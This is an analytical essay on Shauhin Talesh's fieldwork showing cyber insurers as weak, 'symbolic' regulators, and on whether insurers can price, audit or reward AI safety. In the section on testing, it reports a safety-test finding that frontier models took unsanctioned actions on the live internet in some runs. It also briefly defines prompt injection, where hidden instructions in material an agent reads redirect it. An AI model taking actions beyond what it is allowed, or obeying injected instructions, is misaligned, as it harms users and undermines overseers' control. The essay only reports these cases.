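# Shauhin Talesh's cyber insurance research and what it implies for insuring AI harms

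## How did Talesh study cyber insurers, and what has he said about AI?

Shauhin Talesh, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, studies how companies respond to the laws that govern them. He spent years doing fieldwork among sellers of cyber insurance. In *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (2025), he concluded that insurers had become de facto regulators of their customers' security and were doing the job badly.

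Cyber insurance pays for a firm's own losses from data breaches, privacy violations and cyberattacks, such as a ransom, a week of lost business, or the cost of writing to every customer whose records leaked. It also covers the firm's liability to others, such as when those customers sue. The market barely existed in the 1990s, but by 2022, 45 percent of organizations bought some form of cover, according to US government figures that Talesh cites.

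Before selling a policy, an insurer underwrites it, which means deciding whether to cover the applicant, on what terms and at what price. Underwriters normally rely on loss data, the records of past incidents and what they cost. Cyber insurers have little of it, and it becomes outdated as attackers change their methods.

Insurance also creates moral hazard, because a firm that expects its insurer to pay for a breach has less reason to spend money preventing one. But the insurer then has a reason to prevent breaches, and it can charge careless customers more, exclude certain losses, require particular precautions, or refuse to sell at all. Regulation by insurance is the idea that insurers reduce harm by using these measures to change what customers do. People who want liability insurance to help govern AI rely on the same idea, so a study of data breaches is relevant to their proposals.

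### The dispute over insurers as regulators

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in a 2012 article, *Outsourcing Regulation*, that insurers can regulate conduct better than agencies, legislatures or courts. They reasoned that insurers know more about their customers' risks than officials do and have the commercial skill to act on that knowledge.

The US government had been acting on a version of this belief for some time. A 2003 national cybersecurity strategy described private companies as best placed to handle cyber threats. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security began bringing insurers together to discuss security, on the theory that they could offer more coverage to firms that took preventive measures and base premiums on how well a firm protected itself. In March 2020 a congressional commission was still urging the use of cyber insurance for this purpose. Trey Herr,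 writing in 2021, thought insurers might also discover good security practices, since they see incidents across many customers.

In a 2022 article, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz stressed the limits of regulation by insurance. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found an older example of those limits in the insurance that covers company directors and officers against shareholder lawsuits. Although the insurers had strong financial reasons to discourage misconduct, Baker and Griffith found that they did not monitor the corporations they insured, provide loss prevention programs, or require such programs as a condition of sale. Brokers and risk managers explained that corporate clients did not much value loss prevention advice.

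A financial stake in the outcome is not enough to make an insurer prevent losses. An insurer makes money when premiums exceed claims, and it can achieve that by charging more for a bad risk as well as by reducing the risk. It also has to keep the customer, who may prefer a competitor that asks fewer questions. The disagreement is largely about how often these pressures outweigh the incentive to prevent losses, which depends on the line of insurance.

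Talesh complained that most of this literature was theoretical. Scholars had reasoned from policy wording and economic incentives, and few had observed how insurers try to change a customer's behavior.

### What he collected

Talesh collected his evidence between 2016 and 2022, some of it with Bryan Cunningham, a cybersecurity lawyer who directed a research institute at Irvine. It comes mainly from 70 confidential interviews, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes. He interviewed underwriters, brokers, actuaries and risk managers, as well as the lawyers, forensic investigators, data brokers and security firms who work with insurers. He asked how the industry understands privacy law and cyber risk, how it shapes a firm's response to a breach, and whether its services influence customers' security. Over five years, he also attended eight national industry conferences for people who draft, sell and buy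 these policies.

Talesh's most unusual step was to buy access to one of the three or four big commercial databases that cyber insurers rely on. It held more than 90,000 records of cyber events, drawn from public sources. A broker can enter a client's industry, size and number of stored records and get an estimate of what a breach would cost. Talesh ran 300 such simulations across industries including farming, finance and health care, looking for inconsistencies and for signs that the database was used to persuade buyers to choose higher coverage limits.

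Talesh also read 26 insurance policies to see whether they mentioned particular privacy laws and, if so, whether they rewarded compliance or penalized noncompliance. He compared the security questions on 60 application forms. He reviewed more than 30 risk management services, which insurers offer alongside coverage to help customers prevent, detect and respond to incidents, and transcribed the webinars in which the industry markets them.

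### From Edelman's employers to Talesh's insurers

To interpret this material, Talesh used a theory he adapted from his mentor Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and organizations. Edelman wanted to know why strong civil rights laws had changed American workplaces less than their wording suggested. Her explanation starts with the fact that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination without defining it. Employers still had to show that they were complying, so they wrote policies, opened special offices and set up grievance procedures. In her sample of 346 organizations, 30 had antidiscrimination guidelines by 1969, another 118 adopted them in the 1970s, and 75 more did so in the 1980s.

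Managers ran these procedures with their own concerns in mind, and could treat a harassment complaint as a personality conflict to smooth over. Judges then began to treat the existence of a policy or a grievance office as evidence that the employer did not discriminate, without asking whether it worked. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organizations a law is supposed to control end up supplying its content. The policies are examples of symbolic compliance, which signals obedience to the law but may do little for its purpose.

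Talesh puts an insurer in the middle of this account. The six stages of his "new institutional theory of insurance" are easier to follow with an example, such as a retailer that stores customers' card numbers.

In the first stage, the retailer faces a patchwork of state and federal privacy rules, some highly technical and some asking only for "reasonable" security, and a government that prefers partnership with business to direct orders. In the second, the retailer needs to show that it is complying, so it writes procedures or turns to a cyber insurer, whose policy comes with services and outside specialists. In the third and fourth, the people who tell the retailer what the law requires are mostly not lawyers, and they interpret it according to their own concerns. Managers care about efficiency and discretion, and insurance people care about exposure to lawsuits and fines. In the fifth,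 those priorities are put into practice through security scans, databases and predictive tools. In the sixth, legislators, regulators and rating agencies come to accept the insurer's tools and services as evidence of good security without checking that they work.

Talesh's account differs from Edelman's in two ways that matter here. Edelman's employers influenced judges, whereas Talesh's insurers influence legislation, regulation and private standards. Edelman also describes the employer's own policy as symbolic, while in Talesh's account the outside body that is supposed to supervise the firm may be symbolic too.

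Talesh had tried out much of this before he studied cyber insurance. In work from 2015, he examined the insurance that pays employers' costs when workers sue for discrimination, and found that insurers' guidance dealt more with avoiding litigation than with running a fair workplace. His CV, UCI Law's *Shauhin Ahmadi Talesh*, also lists a 2015 article titled *A New Institutional Theory of Insurance*. His cyber fieldwork began in 2016 and extended a framework he already held, so the book is better read as a detailed application of the theory than as an independent test of it.

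Talesh became more critical of cyber insurers as the evidence came in. In a 2018 article he called them "compliance managers" because they were shaping how customers' legal, technical and public relations departments prepared for a breach. Talesh and Cunningham (2021) drew on 60 interviews for *The Technologization of Insurance* and judged the effect of insurers' new technology "largely symbolic". In *Cyber Insurance and Cybersecurity Policy*, a review of a history of cyber insurance by Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, Talesh (2022) called the idea that an insurer-led market could be the main answer to cybersecurity "fundamentally flawed". By the time of the book, he was using the term "symbolic regulator" for an insurer whose interventions confer legitimacy without delivering the improvements claimed for them.

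### How far the evidence reaches

Seventy interviews, eight conferences and a collection of application forms are good evidence of how an industry works and why its members behave as they do. If underwriters say in confidence that competition stops them from demanding better security, that is very valuable evidence, because it contradicts what the industry tells its customers. Talesh could also check his sources against one another. If an insurer described its questions to applicants as thorough, for example, he could read the application form.

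The study did not measure outcomes, so it cannot compare breach rates at insured and uninsured firms, or at the same firms before and after they bought a policy. Talesh writes that insurers have failed to curb breaches, but he infers this from how insurers and their customers behave. Customers leave the preventive services unused, and insurers competing for business do not reward good security or punish bad, so he reasons that security does not improve much. This is a sensible inference, but it could miss firms that install better defenses before they apply because they expect questions about security on the form. Conversations with people in the insurance trade are a poor way to find out how often that happens.

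Talesh's theory explains how an insurer's practices come to look legitimate and why officials accept them. It cannot show whether the practices work, because effective practices could gain legitimacy and acceptance in the same way. Talesh acknowledges that deference is harmless where insurers really do protect privacy, and writes that the lesson of the book is "not that insurers are always ineffective regulators". He wants the debate to move to the conditions under which they succeed. Determining whether a given intervention is symbolic requires looking at its results, and for cyber insurance his evidence about results was indirect.

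They also stop in 2022. One of his main explanations is a soft market, a period when insurers compete hard for customers, so prices are low and conditions lenient, and soft markets eventually end. Later evidence is mixed. The Geneva Association (2026), a research body of the insurance industry, describes cyber insurance as a potentially powerful but "under-realised" governance mechanism. Its summary cites a 2024 survey in which 76 percent of companies had increased their security spending in order to apply for cover. More spending does not necessarily mean fewer breaches, and the industry publicizing the figure has a product to sell. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the view that insurance does not change behavior, and it fits the possibility that companies improve their security before they apply, which Talesh's methods would tend to miss. But the Washington think tank FDD (2026)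 told the US Treasury in May 2026 that cyber insurance is not improving cybersecurity behavior. FDD was asking for a federal program to reinsure cyber risks, so it also had an interest in the claim it made.

### His record on AI

Talesh has written a fair amount about AI, nearly all of it about AI as a tool that insurers use. In their article, he and Cunningham describe insurers turning to AI and large data sets to underwrite, set prices and manage claims because they lack ordinary loss data. The article defines AI broadly, as "computational techniques for predicting future outcomes based on analysis of past data". That definition fits a model that scores an applicant's security, but it was not written for systems that write software or act on a user's behalf, which are among the systems whose harms insurers now have to consider.

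Both the article and the book call for "algorithmic justice", by which Talesh means, roughly, that data-driven systems should serve consumers' privacy and fair treatment as well as efficiency and profit. This concerns how insurers and data companies use people's information, which is a separate matter from who should pay when an AI system injures somebody. An insurer's use of a model to grade a hospital's defenses against hackers would fall within Talesh's subject. His published work does not deal with cases where AI is the source of the insured loss, such as a patient suing because the hospital's diagnostic software misread a scan.

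Talesh's public record contains no statement on AI liability insurance, though he may have made a remark that nobody listed. His faculty page, UCI Law's *Shauhin Talesh*, covers publications, talks and press appearances into the summer of 2026, and none concerns insurance for harm caused by AI. The closest recent item is a 2026 piece for the American Bar Association on whether cyber insurers can provide cybersecurity. On his CV, AI appears only in the title of his article with Cunningham and in the titles of talks presenting it. His Lawfare review of Wolff's book does not discuss AI. The abstract for his October 2025 talk, in UC Irvine's *Civil Justice Colloquium* (2025), mentions algorithmic justice but is otherwise about cyber insurance. UCI Law's page on its faculty's AI work lists only a press quotation from Talesh about preventing data breaches and a lecture he gave on how technology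 is changing insurance.

Other scholars have applied the argument to AI, including two whose earlier work is closely related to Talesh's. Schwarcz had written with Abraham on the limits of regulation by insurance, and Wolff had written a history that Talesh reviewed. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) took up the question in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, just after California enacted SB 53, which requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. Unlike a bill the governor had vetoed a year earlier, SB 53 does not center on liability.

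## Can insurers price AI risk well enough to reward safety?

An insurer's pricing rewards safety only if the premium falls when the customer becomes safer. For example, a hypothetical company that uses AI to handle customer orders has expected insured losses of $1 million a year. A safeguard costing $200,000 a year would cut those losses by 40 percent, to $600,000. The insurer adds 20 percent to expected losses to cover its own costs and profit. If the premium reflects the actual risk, it falls from $1.2 million to $720,000, so the company spends $200,000 to save $480,000.

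Now suppose the insurer bases the premium on the company's revenue. If the company buys the safeguard, its premium stays at $1.2 million and the insurer keeps all $400,000 saved on claims. The company's only reason to buy the safeguard is then to reduce any losses the policy doesn't cover.

The insurer does not need perfect knowledge to reward the safeguard. A discount of one-sixth would cover the safeguard's cost, so the insurer would only have to believe that it cuts losses by about 17 percent. Talesh's evidence suggests that cyber insurers often failed to reach even that judgment.

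### How cyber insurers set their prices

Insurers could use application forms to learn about a customer's security, but two-thirds of the 60 forms Talesh read had no probing questions. On most forms, applicants had to say whether they had a privacy and security policy, but only two forms required proof. Only 17 required applicants to say how long they would need to restore their systems after an attack. The answers also depended on who filled in the form, since a finance chief may not know what the security staff know.

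Insurers therefore turned to outside scans. A security company looks for weaknesses visible from the internet, such as outdated software, and gives the applicant a score. But these scans cannot detect weaknesses inside the network, and they can miss data the applicant has stored with a cloud provider. They also raise false alarms. Some companies leave decoys open to catch attackers, and a scan may lower their scores for it. None of the experts Talesh interviewed could offer data showing that the scores predicted losses. Insurers often kept the results from the applicant, who then had no chance to fix the problem.

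It is also unclear how much the scores affected prices. One insurer with a forensics background challenged Talesh and Cunningham to find a single underwriting guideline that tied a score to a price. Another underwriter said that outside data fed directly into the company's ratings, so practice varied. But a chief information security officer described a renewal in which the company corrected earlier answers from yes to no where a colleague had guessed. Although the officer expected to pay more, the insurer lowered the premium and didn't ask about the changes.

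Insurers gave smaller buyers the least attention. A business with revenue under $250 million might answer three or four questions online and have a policy within minutes. One broker said the commission on such a policy was too small to pay for a long conversation. Large companies could get meetings with the insurer's own engineers. Insurers mostly took everyone else's answers on trust and checked them after a claim, when they could void the policy if the answers were false.

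Insurers blamed the soft market, in which a demanding insurer would lose the buyer to a competitor. This explains why they rarely insisted on improvements, but it explains the lack of discounts for safer applicants less well. An insurer that could identify the safest applicants would gain by offering them lower prices than its rivals did. Few insurers did this, which suggests that they could not identify those applicants or did not trust the tools designed to do so.

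Most of the interviews behind these findings date from 2019 and 2020, so they describe pricing before insurers had fully adjusted to the spread of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

### What the purchased database showed

Insurers with few claims of their own relied most on databases like the one Talesh bought. That database drew on public records, so it missed any breach that stayed private. An industry with few recorded incidents may therefore be safe, or it may not disclose its incidents. Insurers had better records, but many would not share them with data providers because they feared helping competitors.

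In one simulation, Talesh chose a $1 million coverage limit for construction companies with revenue between $100 million and $250 million. That limit would have fully covered 92 percent of the recorded losses. The other two losses were about $1.55 million and $18.6 million. According to the database, they exceeded the limit by an average of about $9.1 million. Without the larger one, the figure was about $550,000. Talesh found the same pattern in most of his simulations, and brokers told him they used charts from such simulations to nudge clients toward higher limits.

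He concedes that including extreme losses is not necessarily a mistake. Rare, very large losses are a main reason to buy insurance, and deleting them would make a low limit look safer than it is. The better objection is that an average of two events is a very weak basis for a purchase. Not all the errors favored the broker. Where the database lacked a real loss figure, the provider filled in a simulated one, which in another of Talesh's examples reduced the average excess from $5 million to about $3.2 million. Buyers could not find out how the provider produced these numbers.

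The gap that matters more for rewarding safety is that the database held almost nothing about what precautions the breached companies had taken. An underwriter could use it to estimate that hospitals lose more than farms, or that large hospitals lose more than small ones, but not whether hospitals with a particular safeguard lose less than those without it. One broker gave the example of two health systems with equal revenue and equal numbers of patient records but completely different computer systems, and said the benchmark assigns both the same risk.

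### Why AI may repeat the problem

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argued in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that AI insurers would struggle for similar reasons to cyber insurers: many incidents go unreported, the risk changes fast, outsiders find AI systems hard to assess, and many customers depend on a few models.

Cyber insurers' heavy ransomware losses in 2019 and 2020 are a warning for AI insurers. Past data breaches were a poor guide to those losses, because the cost of stopping a factory's production for a week has little to do with how many customer records it holds. Insurers may also have made the risk worse. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers arguably helped finance the attackers by routinely reimbursing ransoms.

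Insurers already lack data on AI risk. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in the London insurance market, surveyed 144 market participants. According to CSIS, the survey found that most answers rested on opinion rather than data, and that insurers collected little information about customers' use of AI.

CSIS also argues that the average loss is impossible to determine. Its examples range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It wrongly attributes the whole range to systems that confidently generate false content. The Anthropic case concerned pirated copies of books, and another example, a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, was a deepfake fraud. An underwriter would price these as separate risks, each with a narrower range of losses but fewer past cases to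 learn from.

The most capable AI models may be getting harder for insurers to assess. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate them because developers restrict access to some models and the best models now score near the top of many public tests. It said insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

Insurers also face the risk that customers who depend on the same few AI models will suffer losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss in a given year. Expected losses are $100 million. If the losses are independent, the actual total will almost always fall between $70 million and $130 million. If instead all the customers use the same model, and the only danger is a fault that would hit everyone at once, the insurer has a 99 percent chance of paying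 nothing and a 1 percent chance of paying $10 billion. The expected loss is still $100 million, but the insurer now needs access to $10 billion to cover the worst case.

Premiums have to cover the cost of that capital. Much of the price then depends on the model's developer, and a customer's own precautions may earn only a small discount even if the insurer can verify them. This follows from how insurers pool risks and is not one of Talesh's findings, although his interviews show cyber insurers worrying about a similar problem. One underwriter imagined discovering that 5,000 of 30,000 customers relied on the same cloud provider. On correlated losses, the difference between AI and cyber insurance looks more like one of degree, although CSIS treats it as a major difference.

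Some differences from cyber risk make AI risk easier to price. A report that a model invented a medical billing code gives attackers little help, as CSIS points out, whereas a report of an unpatched security flaw might help them. Many AI errors also don't involve an adversary who will change tactics once a defense works. Because so many companies use the same models, insurers could use a good test of one model for thousands of policies.

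### The market for AI cover in 2026

Insurers use nine criteria, published by the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner in 1982, to decide whether a risk is insurable. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied them to generative AI for the Geneva Association in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*. CSIS reports the result inconsistently. In its summary and detailed discussion, three criteria fail, five are under strain and one passes, while in its list of key judgments three fail and the other six are at risk. Both versions include the largest possible loss and the insurer's inability to see what the customer knows among the failures, but the third is the average size of a loss in the detailed discussion and the frequency of losses in the key judgments. The first count is more likely to be right, since the detailed discussion covers each criterion in turn.

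That second failure leads to adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. The Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries found some sign of it. The most willing buyers were heavy users of generative AI and companies that had already had serious AI incidents (Carrier Management, 2025). If an insurer charges everyone the average price, these customers pay too little for their risk, and safer ones have reason to leave.

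Many insurers are preparing to avoid the risk through AI exclusions, policy clauses that remove some or all AI-related losses from coverage. Standard wordings became available to US insurers in January 2026, and CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed to use exclusions during the year. In April, the technology publication The Information reported that state commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of the requests. One filing, by W.R. Berkley, would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose coverage just because a plaintiff alleged that AI was used. In July, the company that drafts the standard wordings confirmed that it was working on exclusions for AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf.

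An approved filing lets an insurer exclude AI harms, but the insurer might never do so. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to do so. Many existing policies do not mention AI and probably cover some of its harms by default. Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, another scholar of insurance law, argued in May 2026 that worries about insurability would prove exaggerated. They noted that insurers were already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and they expected a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyber.

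CSIS also reproduces a grid from the Geneva report that sets 14 AI risks against eight lines of business insurance. The grid marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count makes coverage look scarcer than it is, because a company needs only one policy to cover a given loss. For example, ordinary liability insurance still covers bodily injury from a defective AI product, though most other lines do not.

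Specialist insurers have started to sell explicit cover:

| Insurer | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Pays when a model's performance falls below an agreed level; on sale since 2018 |
| Armilla AI | Covers underperformance, false outputs and regulatory violations, up to $25 million |
| AIUC | Covers AI agents, up to $50 million |
| Testudo | Covers lawsuits over companies' use of generative AI; launched January 2026 |
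| CFC | Added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026 |
| AXA XL | Added generative AI cover to its cyber policy in 2024, for companies developing or deploying their own models |

These limits are small compared with the largest losses. OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that amount.

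Neither silent cover nor an exclusion puts a price on AI safety, but they affect behavior differently. In the invented example at the start of this section, a company whose policy excludes AI losses would bear the full $1 million itself. It would buy the safeguard because it would gain $400,000 by spending $200,000. Having no insurance can therefore encourage more care than having badly priced insurance, but only if courts would make the company pay for the harm and it has the money to do so. A small firm facing a claim that would bankrupt it has less reason to care how far the damages exceed its assets.

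### Could tests and incident reports replace a loss history?

The main reply to this pessimism is that AI insurers don't have to wait decades for claims to accumulate, because they could test models directly and use the incident reports that new state laws require.

Testing an AI system gives underwriters part of the information they need. Expected claim costs are roughly the number of times customers use a system, multiplied by how often it fails, the share of failures that lead to a claim, and the average cost of a claim. A hospital's software might read 100,000 scans a year, and a good test might show that it misses a tumor in 0.5 percent of them, or 500 scans. If 1 percent of those misses lead to claims averaging $400,000, the insurer should expect to pay $2 million a year. If 2 percent do, it should expect to pay $4 million. Testing the software cannot show which estimate is right, because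 that depends on whether doctors catch the errors, whether patients sue and what courts award.

Munich Re's product avoids this difficulty by insuring the model's failure rate. The insurer and customer agree on a measure of accuracy, and the policy pays when the model falls short. This works best for a narrow task with a clear right answer, such as screening mortgage applications. It would be much harder to agree on a measure for an agent that writes software, sends messages and spends money.

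AI agents may also behave differently in use than in tests. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. An underwriter could infer from this that the behavior was not a one-off under those conditions, but not how often it occurs among paying customers, who use the models for other tasks and under other controls, or how much any resulting harm would cost. A developer can also update its model during a one-year policy, which makes earlier test results less useful.

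Incident reports could help insurers price events that tests do not produce. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 1, 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois has also adopted a 72-hour rule. These laws mainly cover severe events, such as the loss of control of a model that results in death or injury. But most companies buying AI insurance are businesses that use models, and their claims are more likely to come from bad advice, biased hiring or faulty transactions, few of which will appear in developers' reports. SB 53 also limits financial penalties to $1 million, as Schwarcz and Wolff note, which is a weak deterrent for a very large company that would rather keep an incident quiet.

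Experience with cyber insurance suggests that reporting duties alone would not give insurers enough data to reward safety. Most US states already required companies to tell customers about data breaches when Talesh did his research, but the large database he bought could not show which precautions worked. To support a discount for safety, AI reports would have to include the safeguards in place, the cost of the harm and some measure of how heavily the company used the system. Insurers would also need comparable information about companies that had no incident, because a list of failures alone cannot show that a safeguard prevents them.

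Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardized incident data, and CSIS supports a shared national database. Either would be more useful to underwriters than current state laws. But rare catastrophes would remain hard to price, because even complete reporting would produce only a few cases.

Insurers may be able to offer discounts before they can set accurate premiums. An insurer can be unsure whether a company's expected losses are $1 million or $3 million and still have good evidence that a safeguard cuts them by a third. Well-designed tests that compare the same system with and without the safeguard could provide that evidence before a long claims history exists. But insurers would have to trust the results enough to charge less, and the cyber insurers Talesh studied rarely charged less because of security scores.

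## Would insurers' audits and standards make AI safer?

An insurer that cannot put a price on a safeguard can still provide it to customers or require it as a condition of coverage. Cyber insurers have tried both, and companies that want to insure AI are copying them. Talesh had a low opinion of the results, but insurers have become more demanding since most of his interviews.

### What a cyber insurer supplies besides money

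Suppose a chain of clinics applies for cyber insurance. It fills in a questionnaire, and a security firm scans its systems from outside. Once the policy starts, the insurer offers preventive risk management services, which the clinics are free to ignore. These services include a website with staff training, password tools, virus scans and templates for a breach response plan. The clinics may also get about five hours of a security engineer's time and a rehearsal in which managers talk through an imaginary attack.

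A year later, someone steals the patient records. The clinics call a hotline and reach a breach coach, a lawyer from the insurer's list of approved outside firms, called its vendor panel. The coach works out which state laws require the clinics to notify patients, and often guides the choice of forensic investigators, who find out how the thieves got in. A public relations firm deals with the damage to the clinics' reputation, and another company monitors the patients' credit. The policy covers these costs, but if the clinics hire their own lawyer instead, the insurer may pay only part of the bill or none of it.

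Buyers told Talesh that they regularly used the help available after a breach and liked having it all in one place. They hardly used the preventive services. More than one risk manager estimated that fewer than 10 percent of buyers used them, and a former underwriter gave a similar estimate.

Some customers feared that the insurer would use what it learned to fight a later claim. Others thought the services were poor, which is unsurprising because, as one security expert pointed out, a $20,000 premium can't pay for $120,000 worth of security. Insurers still kept adding services because these helped sell policies. Brokers would ask what services came with a policy even if the client was unlikely to use them.

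Customers may have been adequately protected even if they rarely used their insurer's services. Talesh notes that large companies often had their own tools or hired security firms directly, so they had little need for the insurer's version. His evidence is more worrying for small firms, which were less likely to have an alternative.

A good investigation after a breach could prevent the next one, but Talesh heard that this often didn't happen. He was told that panel law firms handled many cases at discounted rates, gave much of the work to junior lawyers and seldom advised clients on lasting improvements. One of his main sources for this was a lawyer outside the panels, who had a commercial reason to complain. But Talesh also cites a 2024 study by Daniel Arce, Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme suggesting that customers accept the provider the insurer recommends even when the panel includes more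 efficient ones.

The lawyers can also stop the insurer from learning which safeguards work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) describes insurers as among the few organizations that can see from claims how security measures affect results. But according to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers often don't know which safeguards a customer had at the time of a breach. The lawyers who oversee the investigation sometimes don't want anyone to record or share that information, because a plaintiff could use it in court.

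### How a security tool becomes the norm

In Talesh's theory, insurers and security firms first promote a tool, and companies come to see it as part of responsible practice. In the last stage, officials accept insurers' tools as evidence of good security.

Vague laws make this easier. California lets residents sue over a data breach only if the company failed to maintain "reasonable" security, but neither the statute nor insurance policies define the word. Of the 26 policies Talesh read, 15 mentioned HIPAA, the federal law on health records, but none rewarded customers for complying with privacy law. Almost all covered fines for violations where the law allowed such coverage.

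His main example is multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. In January 2015 the health insurer Anthem announced that attackers had stolen the personal information of about 79 million people. HIPAA did not require multi-factor authentication, but law firms that work with cyber insurers began urging health care companies to adopt it, and many did. About four years later, a privacy lawyer told Talesh that state attorneys general and insurance departments now focused on whether companies had it. The lawyer was telling clients that it had become the standard of care, the level of caution the law expects.

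The example shows that a norm can form without anyone testing it first. It is an odd example to use as evidence that such norms are ineffective, because multi-factor authentication is useful and Talesh recommends it himself. He also accepts that standards developed by insurers and security firms may turn out to be the best available.

The evidence for the final step, deference by officials, is uneven. A firm that sells analytics to insurers told Talesh that the rating agency Standard & Poor's had included some of the firm's analysis in a report that companies could buy about themselves. The firm also said it had helped state regulators work out how to evaluate insurers' cyber exposure. Talesh had found that such data was often unreliable, so he worries that regulators are adopting its flaws. But much of this evidence comes from one interview with a firm that had an interest in sounding influential.

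His evidence about the federal government comes from public documents and is stronger. In 2011 a Commerce Department task force called cyber insurance an "effective, market-driven way of increasing cybersecurity". In 2020 the congressional commission on cybersecurity admitted that insurers had not yet lived up to this promise, but treated the problem as fixable. It blamed poor data and a lack of standards, and still wanted the government to help the market grow.

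### What happened when insurers started insisting

Talesh's book contains a good counterexample to his main finding. At-Bay, an insurer founded by people with technology backgrounds, refused to cover companies that had left remote desktop ports open to the internet. These ports let employees control an office computer from home, and attackers often use them to get in. Attacks through these ports accounted for almost a quarter of the ransomware losses insurers paid in 2018 and 2019.

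At-Bay also rescanned its customers about once a month. When the pandemic sent employees home, some customers opened unprotected ports mid-policy, and At-Bay told them how to fix the problem. About half did so within a day, and perhaps another 20 percent within two weeks. An At-Bay expert told Talesh that about three customers still had open ports and that the company's claims were less than half as frequent as the industry's. The claims figure comes from At-Bay, which chose its own customers, so we can't tell from it how many breaches the rule prevented. But customers did close the ports, at a time when most insurers were saying that competition made such demands impossible.

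After the ransomware losses of 2019 and 2020, other insurers became stricter. By May 2021, several in North America were refusing to cover companies without multi-factor authentication, according to a broker quoted in Tech Newsday's *Cyber Insurers Now Demanding Corporations Have MFA* (2021). Woods, in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, argues that brokers had spent two decades steering business to the underwriters with the lowest standards and prices. He thinks ransomware created an opportunity for insurers who could assess customers' security and push them to improve it.

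Research by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, shows the same change. Its 2021 report found that cyber insurance had failed to improve security practices as people had hoped, according to Help Net Security's *Cyber insurance failing to live up to expectations*. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), which drew on interviews and workshops with experts, reported that underwriters had tightened their security requirements, but that the effect on the number and severity of attacks "remains to be seen". A passage quoted in RUSI's *No evidence organizations with cyberinsurance more likely to pay ransom* (2023) says there was growing evidence that insurance was raising minimum standards, particularly among small and medium-sized firms.

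Small firms got the least attention from the insurers Talesh studied. A simple rule may suit them better than advice, because an underwriter can apply "no multi-factor authentication, no policy" to thousands of small customers without talking to each one at length. In the UK government's *Insuring Resilience*, a survey of small and medium-sized firms, 65 percent had to meet specific security requirements, and half of those spent between £5,000 and £25,000 to comply.

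Insurers still have to find out whether customers are telling the truth. CIO Dive reported that insurers were pressing security teams to prove that they maintained their controls, and that disputes over claims often centered on practices such as multi-factor authentication. Customers who know this have a reason to keep their controls working, but others may learn only after a breach that their insurer won't pay.

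Marsh, a large insurance broker, has produced some of the best evidence on which security controls are associated with fewer claims. It compared companies' answers about their security with their claims from November 2020 to November 2021. According to Taylor Fry's *Effective cyber hygiene*, the measure with the largest effect was hardening, which means applying secure settings to servers, software and network devices. Insurance Business' *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* describes a later Marsh report on software that monitors laptops and workstations for intruders. Each 25 percent increase in the software's use was associated with a 10 percent fall in the probability of a breach. Companies with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication were 9 percent less likely to have an incident than those with weaker forms.

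These are correlations, and a company that installs such software everywhere is probably careful in other ways too. Marsh also measured the controls, not the reasons for adopting them, so its data don't show how many companies adopted them because an insurer insisted.

An insurer's claims can fall without any firm becoming safer, because the insurer can drop its riskiest clients. For example, an insurer might cover 1,000 firms, of which 800 have multi-factor authentication and a 2 percent chance of a breach each year, and 200 lack it and have a 10 percent chance. The insurer should expect 36 breaches a year. If it drops the 200, its breach rate falls from 3.6 to 2 percent, but the expected total across all 1,000 firms is still 36 unless some of the 200 improve. If half of the 200 adopt multi-factor authentication and become as safe as the 800, the total falls to 28. Mott, Turner and colleagues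 (2023) make a related point in *Between a Rock and a Hard(ening) Place*, concluding that insurance can at best help reduce the ransomware threat "for those that can access it".

Most of this evidence postdates Talesh's interviews, and he acknowledges that the market changed. He says that whether insurers now require better security as a condition of cover is an unanswered empirical question. The later evidence suggests that many do, but it is much weaker on how many breaches these requirements have prevented.

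### Who checks the AI, and who pays?

The most developed AI counterpart comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. It plans to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents, and its backers include a cofounder of Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. They address dangers that older security certificates omit, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

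Sources differ on who checks AI systems against AIUC-1. When AIUC launched, InsurTech Analyst's *InsurTech startup AIUC launches with $15m seed funding* said that the company tested systems against its own standard. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes audits by third parties. Both compare AIUC-1 to SOC 2, a security audit whose results software companies commonly show to customers. A company seeking a SOC 2 report normally hires and pays its own auditor. If AIUC-1 works the same way, an auditor who fails too many clients risks losing business to a more lenient one.

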